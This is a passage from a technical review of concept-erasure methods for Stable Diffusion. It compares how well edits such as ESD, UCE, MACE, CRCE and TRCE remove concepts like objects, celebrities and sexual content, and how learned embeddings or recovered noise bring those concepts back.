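Kowalczuk and colleagues also used their search to build a stronger edit, called adversarial fine-tuning. They first used a pruned model to generate replacement images that resemble the memorised image without copying it. During training, they kept searching for embeddings that produced the memorised image, and adjusted all of the U-Net's weights so that these embeddings produced the replacements instead. Training on ordinary captioned images at the same time protected the model's other abilities.

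After five passes through the training data, the search recovered 2% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% from version 2.0. General image quality in version 1.4 was slightly better than before. The same search recovered 98% of the images after ESD, 97% after the method of Kumari and colleagues, and 39% after SISS, a method for removing individual images. The first two methods are designed to remove concepts, so their failure on individual images isn't surprising.

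The team infers that removing an image requires changes throughout the model. That may be right, but their edit differed from ESD both in how much of the model it changed and in training on many inputs for each image. A version that trained only small added matrices failed, though such matrices restrict the kind of change as well as its size. A clearer test would train on the same inputs but change only a few layers.

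### From one image to a common object

The results for memorised images don't transfer directly to a concept like "car". The search could freely adjust all 59,136 numbers in the text embeddings (77 positions of 768 each), whereas prompts can reach only a tiny part of that space. The 100 scattered embeddings therefore show that many inputs can lead to the same image, but they don't show that many different wordings can. Few wordings seem to, since four random tokens were enough to stop the copying.

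"Car" differs because the unedited model draws cars for many ordinary wordings, and any car counts as a success. We would expect scattered inputs to produce cars even if the model had a single representation of a car. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress the difference between removing one photograph of a car and removing the ability to draw cars.

The warning about testing still applies. An edit that stops the model from responding to one caption may have broken only the link between that caption and the concept. But the search can't measure how many representations there are, because finding 100 inputs that reproduce an image doesn't mean the network stores 100 copies of it.

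### Redirecting the prompt or removing the ability

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025; not the team behind MACE) distinguish two ways an edit could erase a whole concept. It could redirect the prompt, so that "car" no longer guides the model towards cars, although the model can still draw them. Or it could remove the ability to draw cars, making pictures of them improbable whatever the input. In the second case, "car" might still guide the model towards cars, but the model would draw the nearest thing it can.

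They erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Four were UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD. The other three were:

- Gradient ascent, as in Fuchi and Takagi's erasure of Snoopy.
- Task vectors, which come from training a copy of the U-Net to draw the target more often. The method then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO, which searches for inputs that bring the target back and trains the model against them.

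The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, except in the last row, which gives the accuracy for unrelated concepts. A learned embedding is a vector fitted to example pictures of the concept. For the unfinished pictures, the unedited model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest.

| Input | UCE | ESD-x | RECE | ESD-u | Task vectors | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
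|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Learned embedding | 71.2 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Optimised prompt | 26.8 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Unfinished picture | 62.1 | 54.8 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise while drawing | 21.9 | 30.7 | 13.0 | 27.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

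All seven methods look successful when the prompt contains the concept's name, but their results differ when tested with learned embeddings. In that test, the concept came back in more than half of the pictures for UCE, ESD-x and RECE, which change only the cross-attention layers. This is consistent with redirection, since these methods leave the rest of the U-Net unchanged. ESD-u, which trains other layers, gave intermediate results.

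The methods that best resisted attempts to recover the erased concepts also did the most damage to unrelated ones. After gradient ascent, the model drew only about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably, so part of the method's success is general damage. But general damage can't explain all of it, because learned embeddings recovered the erased concepts in only 0.6% of the pictures.

Some of the other tests are harder to interpret. After ten steps, the unedited model has probably already outlined the object, and the edited model may only be completing it. In the test with extra noise, Lu and colleagues ran each prompt several times and kept the picture that CLIP matched best to the concept, which makes the concept more likely to reappear in the results. They also had the edited models fill in a hidden part of a picture. The classifier still recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of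 the results, but it was given the whole picture, including the parts that had never been hidden.

No single type of input recovered everything that remained after an edit. In one example, extra noise brought back a church after learned embeddings and optimised prompts had both failed. Models edited with STEREO resisted embedding and prompt searches well, but completed a fifth of the unfinished pictures recognisably.

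Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model drew in place of the erased concept as the edit grew stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to converge on one replacement, while both versions of ESD produced more varied images. This fits their account of removal, but it's weak evidence on its own, because an edit that redirects "car" to "bicycle" would also produce the same replacement every time.

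### Learned embeddings and recovered starting noise

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared similar inputs after erasing the ten CIFAR-10 objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested Receler, whose training includes optimised prompts. They learned embeddings on either the unedited or the edited model. They also ran the denoising process backwards from a picture of the object to find noise from which the model would generate the object again. They then used an object detector to check the new pictures.

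| Input | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Noise recovered with the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise recovered with the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

An embedding learned on the unedited model usually failed after the edit, but one learned on the edited model usually worked for ESD and UCE. The edited U-Net could still draw the object but needed a different input, which is good evidence of redirection.

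The results with starting noise are less informative. UCE changes only how the U-Net processes text, so with an empty prompt the edited model behaves almost like the original. That would explain why UCE's score is the same whichever model supplied the noise. ESD's score fell to 57.3% with noise from the unedited model, which suggests that ESD also changed how the model generates images without a prompt.

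Weng and colleagues also tested a defence that locates the object early in the denoising process and replaces that region with fresh noise. When the prompt was empty and the noise came from the edited model, the defence lowered ESD's score from 92.9% to 35.1% and UCE's from 94.9% to 54.5%. So the recovered noise probably supplied much of the information about the object.

Of the ten objects, "automobile" was the hardest to suppress with ordinary prompts. It still appeared in 59.3% of the pictures after ESD, 44.0% after UCE and 50.7% after Receler. The team suggests this is because automobiles vary too much in appearance. The counting method may also have contributed, since a detector can find a car anywhere in a street scene. In the MACE test, which used CLIP to assess the whole picture, UCE had almost eliminated automobiles for the same word.

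### Many starts for one picture

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, studied starting noise in more detail. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though not in every combination. For each picture of an erased concept, they looked for starting noise from which the edited model would reproduce that picture. They argue that if a model has really lost a concept, no likely starting noise should produce an accurate picture of it.

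To measure how likely a start z is, they used its negative log-likelihood:

$$\ell(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2$$

The number of values in z is k = 16,384. For random noise, ℓ averages about 23,250 and rarely differs from that by more than 300. They then compared three distributions of ℓ, for pictures of the erased concept (E), ordinary pictures (R) and random noise (N):

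$$d = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E, N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R, N)}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. If the relative distance d is 1, the starting points for the erased concept are as typical as those for ordinary pictures. A high value means they are less typical, as they should be after a successful erasure.

ℓ depends only on the length of z. A start of typical length could contain the faint outline of a church, which random noise would almost never produce, without changing ℓ. So a start that is "likely" by this measure may be one the model would never receive in normal use.

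The next table compares the unedited model with the range of results across the edited models. Higher decibel values mean a more accurate reconstruction, and 28.7 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 4% of the brightness range.

| Concept | d, unedited | d, edited | Accuracy, unedited (dB) | Accuracy, edited (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 |
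| Parachute | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 | 32.47 | 32.33–32.50 |
| Tench | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 | 31.41 | 31.41 |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 |
| Van Gogh's style | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 | 27.61 | 27.27–27.61 |

The edits made almost no difference to the accuracy. Rusanovsky and colleagues take a relative distance below 1 to mean that an edit worked only on the text and the model didn't forget the concept. But the relative distance for the tench was 0.52 before any edit, so the low value must have another cause, such as the kind of picture. The comparison with the unedited model is more informative, though its result could mean either that the edits left the concept intact or that the test can't detect its loss.

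The team also looked for several noise starting points that lead to the same picture. Beginning from ten unrelated photographs for each target picture, they found ten clearly different starts, though the reconstructions were less accurate. For churches, the average cosine distance between starts was 0.62 to 0.63 after every edit, compared with about 1 for independent random starts. The unedited model also gave 0.63, so the edits didn't create these alternatives. There's no reason to think that each start belongs to a separate representation of a church.

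### Stored knowledge or a flexible generator

Rusanovsky and colleagues count a picture as part of a model's memory if the model can generate it, whether it learned the picture in training or produces it by generalising. This definition is reasonable for someone who wants to block a concept completely, but it doesn't settle whether the model still has a representation of the concept. A flexible generator might reproduce a church by combining walls, windows and sky.

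In one of their own tests, the researchers cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and reconstructed the shuffled image with a model edited to erase "church". After they put the patches back in order, the image's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original photograph's. The model was flexible enough to roughly reproduce a picture that no longer looked like a church, so it probably didn't need a representation of churches to do it.

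However, the model reconstructed the shuffled picture with an accuracy of only 15 decibels, an error of about 18% of the brightness range. The picture's starting point had an ℓ of about 23,890, far outside the normal range, and a separate classifier no longer recognised a church after the picture was reassembled. Reconstruction works better for natural pictures, and a shuffled photograph is too unlike one to show how well the model would reconstruct a realistic object it had never seen.

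Learned embeddings raise the same problem, because fitting one to pictures of a church also provides information about what churches look like. *Finding Dori* has a better control: it applied the same limited search to ordinary images and almost never reproduced them. The equivalent control for a concept would use a model that was never trained on it.

Retraining Stable Diffusion without churches would be expensive, but small models trained on invented objects, as proposed for the frequency hypothesis, could serve the same purpose. One model would learn an object and then have it erased, while another would train on the same data without that object. Researchers would then spend the same amount of time searching each model for embeddings or starting noise that produce the object. If the object were much easier to recover from the edited model, that model would still contain some information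 about it. If it were equally easy to recover from both, the recovered pictures would show only that a generator can be made to produce objects it never learned.

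## Edits that aim at the whole concept

If an edit made with "car" misses "automobile", one remedy is to describe the target more fully. Some methods put the name into many different sentences, while others add synonyms and descriptions. Both can change the results of prompts that a single-word edit misses, but a broader edit can also damage neighbouring concepts, such as trucks.

### The same name in many sentences

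Diversified Unlearning, the method of Pham and colleagues, is an add-on for existing erasure methods. For methods that train the image network on its noise predictions, such as ESD, it replaces the single target prompt with prompts that place the target in different contexts. The anchor appears in the same contexts. If the edit redirects "Barack Obama" to "a man", for example, one training pair could be "Barack Obama waving" and "a man waving". The objective is

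$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,k+c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,k+a)\rVert_2^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,p) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,p)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here c is the target, a is the anchor, k is a context and p is a protected concept. The original weights are θ*, and the new ones are θ. The second term applies only if the underlying method already protects other concepts. Both prompts in a pair have the same context, so training should do little to change how the model draws, for example, someone waving.

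ChatGPT wrote the contexts, usually 20 per concept. Pham and colleagues then generated several pictures for each prompt and kept only the prompts that consistently produced the target.

This approach doesn't work well for UCE, which recalculates the key and value matrices directly. The embedding of "Barack Obama waving" also contains information about waving, so redirecting it damages that too. For UCE, Pham and colleagues therefore mix the embeddings at the positions of the name:

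$$\tilde{v}_i = \alpha v_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} u_{k,i}$$

The vector v_i is the embedding at position i of the name, and u_{k,i} is the embedding at the same position for a related phrase, such as "a man". K is the set of related phrases, which the method also protects. The main experiments use α = 0.999.

At that setting, the mixture is almost identical to the original vector. If the two mixed vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the original and the mixture is about 0.9999995. Pham and colleagues argue that even small changes matter in a space with many dimensions. But when they replaced the related phrases with random noise, the edit removed celebrities equally well and did less damage to others, so a richer description of the target is unlikely to explain the improvement in UCE.

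### Results for celebrities and Mario

Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods: ESD, UCE, ACE, AP and AGE (from Bui and colleagues). A vision-language model rated how closely the people in each picture resembled a reference photograph. The table gives these ratings as percentages. Lower is better for the erased celebrities, and higher is better for the 15 others.

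| Method | Erased, name only | Erased, diversified | Others, name only | Others, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 | 5.50 | 31.68 | 46.15 |
| UCE | 4.48 | 2.83 | 31.42 | 24.40 |
| AP | 13.55 | 6.10 | 14.97 | 51.15 |
| AGE | 18.84 | 12.59 | 6.98 | 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 | 13.53 | 76.72 | 75.05 |

Diversified training made every method better at removing the celebrities. With ACE, the resemblance score fell from 29.45 to 13.53 at almost no cost to other people. ESD and AP improved on both measures. (The two identical figures for AGE look suspicious, and one may be a misprint.)

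The training and test prompts all contain the celebrity's name, so the experiment shows that an edit can carry over to new sentences that name Henry Cavill. It doesn't show that the edit carries over to other ways of referring to him. The result is still useful, because earlier edits could suppress "bird" but miss "red bird".

A test with the video game character Mario addresses synonyms more directly. Some prompts named him, while others described his appearance and his cartoon world without naming him.

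| Method | Simple prompt with name, name-only edit | Simple prompt with name, diversified edit | Description, name-only edit | Description, diversified edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 9.75 | 0.50 | 48.50 | 59.13 |
| UCE | 9.63 | 8.38 | 77.25 | 84.63 |
| AP | 6.13 | 3.25 | 38.13 | 33.75 |
| AGE | 7.38 | 3.88 | 15.38 | 9.38 |
| ACE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.38 | 5.25 |

For the description, AP's score fell only from 38.13 to 33.75, and the scores for ESD, UCE and ACE rose. Scores varied far more with the choice of method than with the added contexts, ranging from 1.38 to 77.25 among the name-only edits. The evidence is limited because the test uses essentially one description and doesn't include a score for the unedited model.

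Contexts may help so little here because the training pairs teach the model to replace the name and leave the rest of the prompt alone. A description without the name contains only text that the model was taught to leave alone. UCE also protects the related words that Pham and colleagues mixed with "Mario", such as "plumber", so it may have preserved part of the description that it needed to suppress.

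Training an edit on varied contexts can weaken its effect on the plain name. In a test that erased five objects at once, ESD kept the target out of the classifier's five best guesses in 93.4% of pictures from simple prompts, such as "Image of Cassette Player". With diversified training, that rate fell to 69.2% for simple prompts but rose from 64.4% to 86.4% for prompts that added a scene, so the edit worked better on the kind of prompt it was trained on. Including the plain name among the training prompts might fix this, but Pham and colleagues don't report such a test.

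### Adding more synonyms

When Chen and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress sexual content, using 20 synonyms worked much better than using one. They also tested other numbers of synonyms, using only the first stage of their method, TRCE. They normalised the objective so that adding prompts wouldn't automatically make the edit stronger.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector still found such content, for ordinary user prompts and for prompts optimised to defeat an edit. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the pictures that the edited and original models generate from ordinary captions. A lower FID means less change.

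| Synonyms | User prompts (%) | Optimised prompts (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.87 | 57.38 | 10.90 |
| 2 | 19.76 | 48.05 | 11.06 |
| 5 | 14.61 | 30.87 | 11.17 |
| 10 | 10.85 | 21.72 | 11.58 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 9.79 | 11.94 |
| 50 | 5.80 | 7.46 | 12.74 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 20 synonyms. Using 50 instead of 20 slightly worsened the result for user prompts and changed ordinary pictures more. Chen and colleagues write that a suitable number of synonyms and templates improves both erasure and preservation, but their figures show a trade-off, since FID rose each time they added synonyms.

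"Sexual content" is a much broader concept than "car", and its synonyms cover different parts of it, so 20 isn't a general recommendation. An object with only two or three common names might need far fewer, provided the edit also includes enough different sentences.

### A list to erase and a list to keep

CRCE, the method of Xue and colleagues, erases other wordings of the target concept along with it and protects neighbouring concepts. A language model lists both. For "horse", the other wordings include "equine", "steed" and "pony", and the protected concepts include "mule", "zebra" and "donkey". The language model also gives each entry a certainty level, which the method converts to a weight from 0.2 to 1.

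The method extends ESD's loss with two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{w \in A} s_w \lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,w) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \in B} s_n \lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,n) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,n)\rVert_2^2$$

At each training step, A is a random sample of M wordings to erase, and B is a sample of N neighbours to keep. The weights s come from the certainty levels. Every wording in A has the same training target, ε_target, as the original name. When the concept to erase is "horse", the model therefore learns to respond to "steed" as it should respond to "horse" after the erasure. The last term keeps the model's predictions for neighbours close to its original predictions.

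Xue and colleagues built CorefConcept, a dataset of 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. Each of these 50 concepts has 15 wordings to erase and 15 other concepts to keep, with 10 of each used for training and 5 for testing. The next table shows their results for objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, as the percentage of pictures that showed the concept.

| Method | Target name (%) | Training wordings (%) | Test wordings (%) | Training neighbours (%) | Test neighbours (%) |
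|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83.33 | 87.22 | 91.60 | 81.17 | 80.63 |
| ESD-x | 3.33 | 37.72 | 39.92 | 73.82 | 69.89 |
| MACE | 2.10 | 12.10 | 9.05 | 62.73 | 9.05 (probably a misprint) |
| CRCE | 1.25 | 12.81 | 26.31 | 85.20 | 79.56 |

CRCE erased concepts under more of their other wordings than ESD-x did, and it did less damage to neighbouring concepts. Some of the improvement carried over to wordings it hadn't trained on, as we would expect if their representations overlap with those of the training wordings. But the target objects still appeared about twice as often for the untrained wordings as for the training wordings, so training on a list of wordings can improve an edit's coverage without making it complete.

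The benefit for test wordings may also be smaller than it looks, because Xue and colleagues seem to have used those wordings to help choose M and N. They tried several values, and the results for their chosen setting, M = 5 and N = 3, exactly match CRCE's figures in the table. The other settings in which M and N differed left objects in 31% to 38% of the pictures for test wordings, not far below ESD-x's 39.92%.

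They suggest that too many entries give the model conflicting signals, because M = N = 10 performed badly, at 54.20%. But M = 10 with N = 5 gave 33.26%, and M = N = 1 gave 55.80%. All four settings where M equals N did badly, including the smallest, so the number of entries doesn't explain the pattern. A difference in how they ran those experiments might explain it.

Another version of CRCE replaced the list with random vectors near the target's embedding. For test wordings, the object still appeared in 62.40% of the pictures, compared with 26.31% for the full method. This version also did worse on the target name, so part of the difference reflects a weaker edit. Still, the result is consistent with the CRCE paper's finding that distance in CLIP's vector space is a poor guide to which wordings belong to a concept.

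For fictional characters, CRCE barely improved on ESD-x for the test wordings (7.46% against 7.73%). For celebrities, the score fell from 10.76% to 1.29%, but even the unedited model seldom drew the right person from these wordings.

### Choosing a close anchor

The anchor also affects how far an edit spreads. Bui and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 25 ImageNet categories in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one category at a time and generated 500 pictures for each of the others. The damage to category j from erasing category e was

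$$\Delta(e,j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j)$$

G_0 and G_e are the percentages of pictures in which a classifier had category j among its five best guesses, before and after the edit. In the graph built from these values, each point is a category and the strength of each connection is the damage.

Most of the damage was to categories similar to the erased one. Erasing "English springer", for example, mainly affected similar dogs and left most vehicles and instruments intact. Two categories that the unedited model already drew poorly, "bell cote" and "oboe", got worse after almost every edit. Erasing one category could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first.

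Bui and colleagues then tried seven anchors for the same target: a synonym, two similar concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. A similar concept gave the best balance between erasing the target and limiting damage. Replacing "English springer" with "Clumber spaniel", another breed, did less damage than replacing it with something unrelated. A synonym did the least damage but failed most often to erase the target.

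The formula for TIME helps explain this. When the anchor is closer to the target, their outputs differ less, so neighbouring concepts, which receive a share of that difference, change less. With a synonym as the anchor, the difference may almost disappear, so redirecting "car" to "automobile" would do little to stop the model from drawing cars.

AGE finds an anchor automatically by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\max_{a}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

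The notation omits the noisy latent and the step for readability. For each target c, the method looks for an anchor a that makes both terms large, then changes the weights to make both terms small. The first term discourages the choice of synonyms as anchors, because their predictions are too similar to the target's. The second favours concepts that the edit is affecting, usually the target's neighbours, and protects them when the weights change. The constant λ balances the two terms. The anchor can be a mixture of several words.

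When Bui and colleagues erased five objects at once, AGE preserved the other five much better than competing methods did. After editing with AGE, these five objects were among the classifier's five best guesses in 95.6% of the pictures, down from 97.6% before editing. The figure was 79.9% for AP and 49.5% for UCE. AGE removed the erased objects from the five best guesses in 95.7% of the pictures.

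In Pham and colleagues' tests, which used more varied prompts, AGE removed five objects in only 64.5% of the pictures. A close anchor can be a reasonable choice despite this result, but it makes success harder to judge, because a classifier may still list "English springer" among its guesses after an edit turns the dog into another spaniel. Another spaniel is also the wrong target for someone who wants no spaniels at all, however well the edit performs.

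### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Tests on unrelated objects can miss the main damage from a broad edit. MACE did little harm to the other categories in its own paper's ten-category test. But when Xue and colleagues used MACE to erase celebrities, similar people who weren't targets appeared correctly in 30.40% of the pictures, down from 93.24% before editing. For objects, the figure for training neighbours fell from 81.17% to 62.73%.

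The anchors may have contributed to the damage to objects. Xue and colleagues used generic anchors for objects, such as "sky" and "ground", following a suggestion in MACE's appendix. Based on Bui and colleagues' results, such distant anchors should damage similar concepts more than close anchors would.

Diversified Unlearning shows that erasing a concept across varied contexts can reduce or increase damage to other concepts, depending on the method. When Pham and colleagues erased five objects, ESD preserved other objects in 63.4% of pictures with the original prompts and 91.2% with varied contexts. For AGE, varied contexts improved erasure from 64.5% to 95.4% but reduced preservation from 93.5% to 76.1%. For ACE, they improved erasure slightly but reduced preservation from 75.3% to 56.8%.

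A description can also damage a neighbour directly. The list for the Joker, Batman's enemy, includes "Gotham City antagonist". This fits the Joker, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 strongly associates "Gotham City" with Batman, and it could no longer draw Batman properly after CRCE erased the Joker using that list.

### Aiming at the picture

No list will contain every possible wording, so another option is to define the target by what appears in the picture. TRCE's second stage does this partway through generation. Chen and colleagues saved half-finished pictures from 100 runs of the original model with prompts for the unwanted content. They then trained the U-Net's self-attention layers and the query matrices of its cross-attention layers with the loss

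$$L_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}-f_{\text{safe}}\rVert_2^2-\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}-f_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2^2+m,\;0\right)\right]$$

The original model supplies f_safe and f_unsafe, its noise predictions for the same half-finished picture with a safe prompt and an unsafe one. The loss becomes zero once the edited model's prediction is closer to f_safe than to f_unsafe by at least the margin m. Training covers predictions with and without a prompt, and a separate term keeps ordinary pictures generated without a prompt from changing.

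Adding the second stage to the first lowered the share of user prompts that produced sexual content from 5.05% to 1.29%, while FID rose only slightly, from 11.94 to 12.08. With the second stage alone, the share was 13.86%, so editing how the model draws the picture wasn't enough while the prompt kept its full influence.

As with ESD-u, training layers that process the picture could help with synonyms. Adversarial fine-tuning for memorised images has a similar aim, since it trains against many inputs that produce the same picture. But a memorised image has one known appearance, whereas the pictures used to define "car" would have to include taxis, racing cars and old cars but exclude trucks. Chen and colleagues tested only the removal of harmful content and artists' styles, so it is unclear how well their second stage would work on a common object.

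### Deciding where a concept ends

An edit that aims at the whole concept needs a boundary, and distances between text embeddings don't provide one. People also disagree about where the boundary should be. CorefConcept reasonably counts ponies but not mules as horses, though someone who wants to remove every horse-like animal would include mules too.

It helps to ask whether each wording refers to the concept and whether the unedited model draws the concept in response.

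| Does the wording refer to the concept? | Does the unedited model draw it? | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Chapel" for a church, if the target includes chapels | Include it in the edit |
| Yes | Rarely | "Top Gun pilot actor" for Tom Cruise | Test it, but don't rely on it for training |
| No | Yes | Paris scenery that includes the Eiffel Tower | Remove the tower and protect the rest |
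| No | No | "Truck" for a car | Protect it if it is a close neighbour |

This practical suggestion, which is not an established procedure, combines the language model's lists in CRCE with the picture check in Diversified Unlearning. Pham and colleagues' check would probably have rejected "Gotham City antagonist" as a training prompt for the Joker if the unedited model drew Batman instead. But checking pictures alone would be a mistake, because "Paris" often produces the Eiffel Tower, and treating the city's name as a synonym for the tower could damage every picture of Paris.

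How to handle the remaining cases should depend on the purpose of the edit. An edit that updates a product's appearance may only need to cover the product's usual names. The owner of a character such as Mario may also want to block prompts that describe him in detail, but not every picture of a plumber with a moustache. Checking the finished picture could then be more precise than suppressing "plumber" and "moustache" inside the model.

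Developers should choose the concept's boundary before they see the results. Otherwise, they can make almost any edit look successful by moving a wording the edit missed outside the concept, or a neighbour it damaged inside. They should then test synonyms, descriptions and close neighbours separately, with at least some wordings that were not used in training or in choosing settings.
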